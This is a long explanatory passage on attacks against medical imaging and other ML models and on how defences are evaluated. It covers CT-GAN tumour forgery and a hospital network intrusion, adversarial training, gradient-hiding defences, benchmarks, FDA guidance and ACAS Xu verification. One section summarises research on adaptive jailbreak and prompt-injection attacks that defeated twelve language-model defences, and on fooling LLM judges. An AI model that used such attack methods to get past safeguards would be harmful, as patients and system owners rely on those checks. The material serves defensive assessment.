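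Vision-language models that interpret medical images are still easy to attack. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports PGD tests on eight kinds of medical image, from CT scans to microscope slides. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did well on clean images, but their accuracy fell to about 25% under attack. Adversarial training during fine-tuning made them much more resistant. Versions that reasoned before answering were also more accurate under attack than versions that answered at once, although they were less accurate on clean images.

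An attacker may be able to disrupt a model without access to it and without computing a new perturbation for each image. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes a single faint noise pattern that works on many microscope images of tissue. The pattern disrupts the internal features that a foundation model computes, which developers use as input for diagnostic tasks. It also degraded foundation models that were not used to design it. If several manufacturers build on the same foundation model, one pattern could affect all their products.

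Closed commercial models are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes a case study in which GPT-4.1 made wrong diagnoses from chest X-rays that had been altered without access to the model. *When Background Matters* (2026) gives examples of misdirected diagnoses by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it attributes to adversarial changes to text. These are general-purpose models that their makers have since replaced, so the results provide little evidence about any particular approved device.

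Some attacks no longer fit the usual definition of a small change. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that a text description can steer. Without changing the generator or the classifier, the attack adjusts the numerical form of the description until the generator produces an X-ray that the classifier gets wrong. The X-ray looks plausible and lacks the added noise of PGD, and a test that limits how much each pixel can change would miss it. But because the generator redraws the image, somebody has to check that the correct diagnosis is still the same, which is safe to assume for a PGD change of five grey levels.

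Manufacturers may also present results on degraded images as evidence of robustness, though these tests involve no attacker. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested models on 40 kinds of image degradation. On questions about images, medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 54%. Models adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the network, degraded nearly twice as much as fully fine-tuned models. Such figures are useful to a hospital with an ageing scanner but, like tests with random noise, they are little evidence of how a model would perform under attack.

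### Who would gain from a wrong diagnosis

Finlayson and colleagues argue that some people within the health system have a motive to attack its models. Many US doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and some perform unnecessary ones. A dermatologist in Florida was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. To prevent this, an insurer might pay for skin surgery only when its own model confirms the diagnosis from a photograph. But the dermatologist takes and submits the photograph, so they could alter it first.

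Drug companies could have a similar motive. Clinical trials of cancer drugs often measure tumours on scans, and if a regulator required a model to measure them, a company could alter the scans to make its drug look effective. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug four years after approval. If the rules obliged insurers to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed retinopathy, they might alter mildly positive images so that the model classified them as healthy.

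These people handle the images as part of their job, so they wouldn't have to break into anything. The scenarios are hypothetical, and each depends on an insurer or regulator letting a model make the decision. The Florida case involved no machine learning. Finlayson and several co-authors brought the argument to the journal *Science* in 2019. It establishes motive and opportunity, but it doesn't show how often such attacks would happen.

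A common objection is that anyone who can alter the image could alter the diagnosis directly. This is largely true of an outsider who has broken into a hospital's records, since changing a line in a report takes no knowledge of machine learning. The objection is weaker in the case of the dermatologist, who controls the photograph but not the insurer's model.

Instead of altering an image, a dermatologist could send the insurer a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for images of the same body filed under another name. An adversarial change would pass both checks because it leaves the identifying features in place.

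A better reply is that a fraudster could limit the fraud to borderline cases, about which specialists often disagree. A human reviewer is unlikely to detect an altered image if the lesion could plausibly be read either way, so the model's verdict decides whether the insurer pays. This argument requires no assumption about image matching, and borderline cases are also where a model is likely to be most useful to an honest insurer.

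Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that an eye doctor could stick an optimised patch on the camera lens without altering any image files. This is less convincing because they tested patches digitally, not through a lens, and anyone who looked at the photographs would see the patch. The patch would also make every patient test positive, which an insurer could notice from the high rate of positive results.

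### Tumours added to and removed from scans

The PGD attacks all fail if a competent doctor looks at the image and trusts what they see, because the image looks unchanged to a person. The software in *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) takes away that safeguard by changing what the scan shows. It adds or removes lung tumours in CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images.

The attack by Mirsky and colleagues uses two generative adversarial networks (GANs), each a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator fills in a missing piece of an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the filled-in version from the original. The researchers trained one GAN on growths 10 to 16 mm across, so its generator fills any gap with a tumour. They trained the other on harmless specks under 3 mm, so its generator fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue.

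To tamper with a scan, the software cuts out a small block, blanks the centre, fills it in using the generator, adds noise that matches the rest of the scan and pastes the block back. A whole scan can have more than 157 million points, too many for the GANs of the time, but the block is only 32 points on each side. Each GAN took 26 hours to train on one graphics card, using free public scans. Once trained, it can alter a scan in milliseconds.

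Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study. Tumours had been added to 30 of the scans and removed from another 30, while ten showed real cancer and ten were healthy. Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind.

| Radiologists' errors | Not told of the attack | Told of the attack |
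|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed cancer where the software had added it | 99% | 60% |
| Found no cancer where the software had removed it | 94% | 87% |

The radiologists read the untouched scans in the first round accurately, recognising cancer in 29 of 30 readings and never reporting it in a healthy patient. They agreed that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

The results section of *CT-GAN* gives higher rates of 99.2% and 95.8% before the warning, and 70% and 90% after it. These match the table if one counts a lung-screening model, which Mirsky and colleagues also tested, as a fourth reader that was fooled every time. In another count in the same paper, the radiologists made errors on removed tumours in 81 of 90 readings (90%) before the warning. These differences do not change the conclusion.

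After the warning, the radiologists spotted tampering with 61% accuracy for added tumours and 39% for removed ones. These figures are less certain than the earlier ones because each is based on only 15 readings. The radiologists also mistook some genuine images for fakes. A hospital that told its staff to watch for tampering would therefore get false alarms, and doctors who doubt real tumours can also harm patients.

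Simpler forgery worked less well. When Mirsky and colleagues used software to paste ready-made tumours into ten scans, the one radiologist who checked them identified all ten, but also called three of ten real cancers fake. The radiologist knew to look for forgeries, so the test doesn't show whether pasted tumours would fool a radiologist who didn't.

The researchers easily gained access to a hospital's scans. With the hospital's permission, they waited one night for cleaners to open the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital network. When they scanned a medical dummy, they could read the images as the scanner sent them, even though the connection was supposed to be encrypted. Within ten minutes they also had the passwords of more than 27 members of staff.

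### Why a better model does not help

CT-GAN changes the correct reading of the image, much as redrawing a 3 into an 8 does. Even a perfect model would report the tumour shown in the altered scan, although the patient does not have it.

Certified robustness has the same problem. A guarantee wide enough to cover an added tumour would require the model to give the same output with and without the tumour, so the model would also miss real tumours of that size.

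Hospitals can instead check that a scan hasn't changed since the scanner made it. The scanner computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's viewer, or the AI device, uses a matching public key to check the signature before opening the scan. Any change after signing, whether an added tumour or PGD noise, makes the check fail, so the hospital doesn't have to anticipate the method of attack.

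DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, supports digital signatures. Some suppliers of image archives offered the feature in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen it in use. Encrypting traffic between machines would stop a device like theirs from altering scans on the way to the archive, but it would not stop an intruder from editing files already stored there. One archive supplier with over 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

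A digital signature proves only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. It cannot reveal that malware altered the scan on the scanner's own computer before signing, or that a patch on a lens made the image false from the start. If the clinic controls the signing key, a signature does little against the insiders whom Finlayson and colleagues describe. An insurer would want the key locked inside the scanner and would have to check signatures itself.

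Software that looks for traces of forgery is a weaker alternative. Mirsky and colleagues tried a method that recognises a camera's characteristic noise, but the unmodified method did not work on their altered scans because CT scanners build images differently.

### What the FDA asks for

Two guidance documents cover these risks. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from January of that year, recommends what manufacturers should submit before selling a device that uses AI. It lists seven threats:

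- data poisoning, which is also a concern for clinical language models
- model inversion or stealing, in which attackers infer details of a model or copy it
- model evasion
- data leakage
- overfitting, which leaves a model unable to cope with modified patient data
- model bias that attackers introduce or exploit
- performance drift, where attackers gradually shift the data a model receives

The last three also happen without an attacker, so a manufacturer could treat them as ordinary quality problems and overlook that someone may have caused them deliberately. The list does not mention forging a scan's contents, which fits better under authenticity and integrity, which the FDA already expects of medical devices in general.

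Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how their security tests address the model's risks, and should run at least fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds software malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. In penetration testing, hired experts try to break into the system. Neither has to include a search for adversarial examples. An X-ray altered by PGD is a valid file, so a device could pass fuzz testing and still misdiagnose every such image. A reviewer who wants PGD results would have to rely on the broader request for an explanation.

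To counter evasion attacks, the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider adversarial training and strict checks that inputs follow expected patterns, and that they explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. Such checks could catch a corrupted file but would probably miss a forged tumour, because CT-GAN makes it look like ordinary anatomy.

The draft also describes plans for monitoring a device's performance and problems in its incoming data after sale, since tests before sale may not control every risk. But the FDA generally does not require such a plan under the 510(k) procedure, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

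In late 2026 this document is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation". The FDA listed it as a second-tier item for fiscal 2026, but on 1 October 2026 the agency made finishing it a top priority for the following 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Guidance on generative AI is at an earlier stage. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August, and draft guidance is among the agency's priorities for the same 12 months.

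The other document, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), is final. It replaced a June 2025 version in February. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the new edition replaces references to an old quality regulation with references to its successor. The AI draft still refers manufacturers to the 2023 edition for details of security controls.

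The recommendations in the final guidance are also non-binding (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026). Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, however, is binding and imposes security duties on makers of "cyber devices", broadly devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers can find more detail on threats to machine learning in AAMI CR515:2025, which HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes as detailed guidance on threat modelling.

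Outsiders cannot easily tell how much adversarial testing manufacturers already do. The FDA publishes summaries of most of its marketing decisions, but the draft places security evidence in a separate part of the submission and lets manufacturers keep trade secrets out of the summary. A summary that does not mention adversarial testing is therefore poor evidence that the manufacturer did none. A hospital choosing a device would have to ask the manufacturer how the device performed under white-box attacks and whether it rejects a scan whose signature does not match.

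## How claimed defences are tested and why many failed

A manufacturer that tests its model against white-box attacks will usually report a percentage, such as 70% accuracy under attack. This figure depends on the tester as well as the model, because a weak search for adversarial examples makes any model look strong. Designers of defences have often searched too weakly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that proved ineffective when researchers re-analysed them. Most of this history concerns image classifiers, on which researchers have tested defences the longest.

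### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The defence with the best record is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the limit:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

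The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. If training brought the whole expression close to zero, no permitted change would fool the model on those images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program estimates it with PGD. Mądry and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each round of training had four steps:

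1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Start from a random point within 8 grey levels of each image and run seven steps of PGD, moving each pixel by 2 levels at a time and staying within the limit of 8.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and the original labels.
4. Shift the weights to lower that loss, then attack the next batch from scratch, because the model has changed.

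The program treats the altered images as fixed when it updates the weights, although different weights would have led to different images. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that this shortcut still moves the weights in the right direction if the altered images exactly maximise the loss and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss under attack kept falling anyway, and they relied on that.

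The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step FGSM at this limit, the networks learned to classify FGSM's images but had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with FGSM at a limit of 12 levels classified 80% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under a strong attack. The network also has to be large, because small ones trained against PGD returned the same label for every image.

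Adversarial training with seven attack steps takes roughly eight times as much computation per round as ordinary training, because each step needs a gradient calculation in addition to the one that updates the weights. The multiple is higher still if the robust model also has to be bigger, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report training a classifier of pictures only 32 pixels wide for 10,000 passes through the data. At the speed they report, and assuming 50,000 images per pass, that comes to about 43 hours on a cluster of Google's TPU chips.

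Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of ordinary test images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. A 20-step PGD attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 45.8%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that papers on robust models rarely give the first of those three numbers, and supplies it for 186 published models. The 98 CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 8 levels were on average 12.0 points less accurate on ordinary images than the best normally trained model. That gap overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best normal model also has a better design. Compared with normal models of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when counting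 only models matched with a normal model of exactly the same design. A manufacturer that offers a robust model could easily supply this comparison by training the same network once more without the attacks.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many designers looked for defences that needed less computation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient unusable makes PGD fail, even if the model still has adversarial examples.

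Suppose a designer rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels, spaced 17 apart on the scale from 0 to 255, before the model reads the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the calculated gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD cannot use it to search for adversarial examples. But if an attacker may shift each pixel by 8 on the original scale, about 8 in 17 pixels will cross a rounding boundary and change by 17, so the average change that reaches the model is still 8. The adversarial examples still exist, even though PGD can no longer find them.

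*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine defences relied on hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to each paper's own threat model.

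The attackers sorted the seven defences by how each obscured the gradient. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, like the rounding above. For these, the attackers ran each image through the real step but used a smooth substitute to calculate the gradient. Other defences altered each image at random, which made any single gradient misleading, so the attackers averaged gradients over many random draws. The rest ran a neural network many times in a row, which made the gradient vanishingly small or enormous. The attackers avoided this long calculation by restating the problem in other variables.

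On colour photographs, six of the seven defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when used alone. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. The two defences that did not hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy, close to what they had reported.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a test has run into a hidden gradient:

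- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- The attacker may change the image without limit and still does not always succeed.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger limit does not give the attacker more successes.

None of these five results should occur if the search works. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit can turn it plain grey, and no classifier can recover the right answer from that. An assessor can look for all five in a test report without access to the model.

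The list can show that a test is unreliable, but researchers soon began to treat the absence of its signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is not proof, because some defences that inject random noise hide their gradients without showing the listed signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said the signs might not cover every case.

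### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed around the defence it targets. Almost no designers ran such attacks on their own defences in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had stopped ineffective defences from being published. They attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most proved no better than an undefended model.

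*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) reports successful attacks on all thirteen defences it examined. The researchers picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so this result is not a failure rate for the field. But they fixed the list beforehand and reported every case. The designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

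For each defence, the team first read the paper and code and guessed which part was stopping attacks. They then chose a quantity for the search to maximise, checked that high values meant wrong answers, and revised the attack when it stalled. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker, as the designers intended. In the adaptive test, one such model kept only 0.16% accuracy, even though it had also been adversarially trained.

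None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technique. The defences' designers had often tested them with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it, or with attacks more complicated than necessary. In several cases, adding the new defence to adversarial training made the model less robust than adversarial training alone. An assessor should therefore not give a manufacturer credit for each extra layer of defence until someone has attacked the whole combination.

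A defence's designers also have less reason than outsiders to keep attacking it, because a failed attack is the result they hoped for. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks need careful tuning to each defence and "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

A regulator cannot commission a research paper on every product, so a standard test is attractive even if it is not adapted to each defence. The usual one for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a tester cannot weaken it by choosing poor settings. Two are versions of PGD that maximise different quantities, and a third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, tries changes to the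 image using only the model's outputs, which makes the test somewhat more reliable against defences that hide gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

AutoAttack's four attacks together find many adversarial examples that PGD misses. A model trained with one method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* has 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack is of little use for comparing undefended models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that it pushes nearly all of them below 10% accuracy, and repeats an earlier criticism that its changes to inputs are easy to detect. Accuracy under AutoAttack is also only an upper bound on certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out.

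RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and corrects the figure when someone finds a better attack. These are some of its CIFAR-10 entries for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, as they stood in April 2026:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained network | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
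| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| First place (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

The top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson and colleagues, who used adversarial training with 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it as first in June. Its accuracy is 93.68% without an attack and 73.71% under attack, so an attacker who knows everything about the model can make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, the best RobustBench model has 75.22% accuracy without an attack and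 42.66% under attack.

Wu and colleagues report better CIFAR-10 results, with 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under attack. RobustBench does not list their model, and they tested it only with AutoAttack. The second figure is plausible because they used adversarial training and nothing that would obviously hide gradients. But MeanSparse's accuracy under attack was even higher until a more thorough attack reduced it.

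MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network. When added to the model in first place, it seemed to raise accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28%. When testers calculated the gradient with a smooth substitute for the operation, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had published in 2018, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly lower than without MeanSparse. In July 2026 Bunzel still named MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at the original 75.28%. The neural ODE model lost seven points to a transfer attack, in which testers used adversarial examples built on the simpler model underneath it. A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is one of the five warning signs.

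The top scores on the list have risen slowly. The best entry from 2020 scores about 66%, the best from 2023 scores 71%, and the best from 2024, the latest year with any entries, scores 74%. Eight years of stronger attacks have lowered the score of Mądry and colleagues' method by less than two points.

### What a limit of 8/255 leaves out

All the CIFAR-10 figures in that table assume an attacker who can only change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Patches, small rotations, the stickers on stop signs, the camouflaged car and the forged tumours all exceed that limit.

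Resistance to one kind of change does not reliably carry over to others. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on examples bounded in L-infinity distance gives limited robustness under other distance measures. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of change and found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness. Talluri also describes an earlier benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack.

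A model that is claimed to resist attacks must pass the test at 8/255, but passing is far from sufficient because the test can include only attacks that are already known.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that designers of defences for language models have repeated the mistakes of 2018. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its developer's rules, and others to stop prompt injection. The designers had mostly tested them against fixed collections of old attacks, or against general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence.

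The team mostly used an automated loop in which a program proposed a text, observed how the defended system responded, scored the result and revised the text. In one version, a language model learned from the scores, and in another it produced variations on the best attempts so far. The team also tried gradient-based attacks, which are less reliable for text because words cannot change by small amounts. It also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

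| Type of defence | Number tested | Examples of earlier results | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | 1% attack success on a fixed set | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 2% attack success on a fixed set | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter that looks for attacks | 4 | Not given | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden check that the attacker does not know about | 2 | Almost no missed attacks | 95% for one, every case for the other |

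The second row shows the same problem that Mądry and colleagues saw with FGSM. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those attacks, but not necessarily others. Training has to generate new attacks against the current model, and nobody has an equivalent of PGD for text that does this well with little computation.

The automated search beat one of the hidden checks 76% of the time without any information about how the check worked. With a full description, it succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy had protected the system in about one case in five.

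These percentages are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each paper's own test procedure and chose the attack most likely to work in each case. They also assumed that the attacker had ample computing power and, in the tests of filters, could see the filter's confidence score, which a customer of a commercial service might not see. The team still considers filters worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

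On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The comparison favours the humans, because a test counted as a human success if any one of hundreds of people succeeded. Even so, a manufacturer that has run only automated attacks on a language model has probably missed weaknesses that a determined group of people would find.

### Why robustness is harder to measure for language models

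An image test has a clear definition of success (a wrong label) and a clear limit on how much the attacker can change the pixels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that tests of language models have neither, so another decade of research may bring little real progress. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and even people may struggle to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. There is also no sensible limit on the attacker's text. The limit on pixel changes is meant to keep the correct label the same, but a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the user typed, so every possible text is a permitted attack.

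Testers usually use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Early judges tended to count any answer that was not a refusal as a success. An attacker can fool the judge as well as the model being tested, and a defence that contains a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score for that reason alone. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Defences can also make a model less useful, and a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. This loss is harder to measure than for an image classifier, because no single accuracy figure captures it.

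The argument is strongest for general-purpose chatbots. In a regulated product, an assessor can often restore a clear definition of a successful attack by naming a forbidden result, such as the assistant sending a patient's record to an outside address or approving an unauthorised payment. The assessor can then check whether that result occurred, without having to judge how harmful a text is. The limit on the attacker is harder to restore. A hospital can restrict who may submit text to the model, but an attacker using a permitted channel can still write anything.

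### AI agents as testers

If adaptive attacks take weeks of expert work, most products will never face one. *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether AI agents could do that work against defences for image classifiers. Each agent received a defence's paper and code and had to produce adversarial examples that defeated the defence. The benchmark contains 24 tidy implementations written as teaching exercises and 51 from real research code. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. Another agent broke 54% and 21%, respectively.

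Those results date from March 2025 and come from models that are now several generations old, so they are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now. The task also suits agents, because a program can check success by counting wrong labels. Nasr and colleagues have since broken most of twelve defences using an automated search in which a language model proposes the attacks, so the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated no longer holds in general.

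More recent work also automates the choice of tests. Talluri's open-source software contains more than 50 attacks, uses earlier results to decide which to try next, and relates its findings to the requirements of NIST and the EU AI Act. It screens models for hidden gradients before running attacks that need heavy computation, and Talluri reports that 92% of its warnings were correct. Its estimate of robustness is about 30 times faster to compute and ranks roughly nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as AutoAttack. Talluri also cites a system by Jin and colleagues in which two cooperating agents record which attacks worked on language models. It reportedly increased attack success by 20% with 46% less computation.

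Cheap automated testing would let a regulator routinely ask for an adaptive attack. Attackers could use it too, so a defence that is safe today only because an expert needs a month to break it may not stay safe for long.

### Judging a reported figure

An assessor given a robustness figure should first know what the attacker was allowed to do. For images, that means the norm used to measure changes, the limit on their size and the attacker's knowledge of the model. Testing at one limit is not enough, because accuracy may collapse just beyond it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests each model at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255, which shows how quickly it degrades. The limit should also fit the product, because small pixel changes are a reasonable way to model an attack on an X-ray file but poorly represent vandalism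 of a road sign.

Evidence that testers adapted their attack to the defence is harder to fake than a robust accuracy percentage. In a good test report, the testers name the component they thought made the model robust, describe how they attacked it, and include the attempts that failed. They also show that the attack could succeed, for example by running it on the same model with the defence switched off. A result from AutoAttack alone is a reasonable start for an adversarially trained image classifier. For a defence that adds randomness, rounding or an extra network, that result can be far from the model's true robustness, as the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all entries show.

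Test results for a defence should include the number of queries, the computing time and the hours of human work available to the attacker. Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known text attack that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries. If a service allows each customer 100 queries a day, the attack would take one customer about seven years. That limit is a real obstacle for an attacker with one account, but not for one with many accounts or a copy of the model. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

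People who did not design the defence should test it, and they need a working copy. *AutoAdvExBench* found 211 suitable papers with public code but could run the defences from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring the manufacturer to supply a running system and a full description of its defences.

Finally, a test result applies only to the version of the product that was tested. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update their language models without announcing it, so researchers cannot tell which system they have tested. A manufacturer that builds on such a model may not know which version it is using either. To be sure, it would need a contract with the supplier that guarantees a fixed version or notice of changes. The product should be tested again after any change to the model, its filters or its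 standing instructions, and whenever someone publishes an attack that breaks a similar defence.

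## Mathematical proofs of robustness and aircraft software

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. For some networks, engineers can prove that no input in a stated range produces a forbidden output. Such a proof gives certified robustness against every evasion attack within that range, including attacks not yet invented. Since 2017, researchers have often tested methods for producing these proofs on a set of small networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft.

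### What the ACAS Xu networks compute

All large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Engineers have been working on a successor, ACAS X. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, recommends turns to the left or right. The developers first stored these recommendations in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the limited memory of certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement for the table, they trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

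*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype of these networks. Each network receives five numbers, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading and speed, and the speed of the network's own aircraft. It returns a score for each of five options, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. The options are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system selects one of 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

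Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so even that many tests leave gaps where a network could give bad advice.

### How Reluplex searches for a proof

Each of the 300 hidden units in an ACAS Xu network is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A unit therefore has two linear cases, active and inactive. Fixing the case for every unit makes the network a linear function. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can then decide whether any input breaks a given rule. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check one by one.

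Reluplex extends the simplex method so that it rarely has to consider both cases of a unit. It works as follows:

1. The user states the opposite of the desired property. To prove that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, the user asks for an input in that region for which it does.
2. The program treats the value entering each unit and the value leaving it as separate variables. It looks for values that satisfy all the linear equations, and for the moment lets some units break the ReLU rule.
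3. It then repairs those units one at a time, which may disturb others.
4. If it has had to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two and assumes that the unit is active in one half and inactive in the other.
5. Along the way, it narrows the range of values that each variable can take. If a unit's input can only be positive, or only negative, the program knows the unit's case and never has to split on it.

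If the search finds values that satisfy every condition, they are a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds for all inputs in the region. Katz and colleagues found that the program often had to split on only about 10% of the units before the narrowed ranges settled the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so some networks may take impractically long to check.

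### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They tested some on most of the networks and others on only one, which gave 171 cases:

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear" is never the worst-rated option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
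| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties, each tested on one network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

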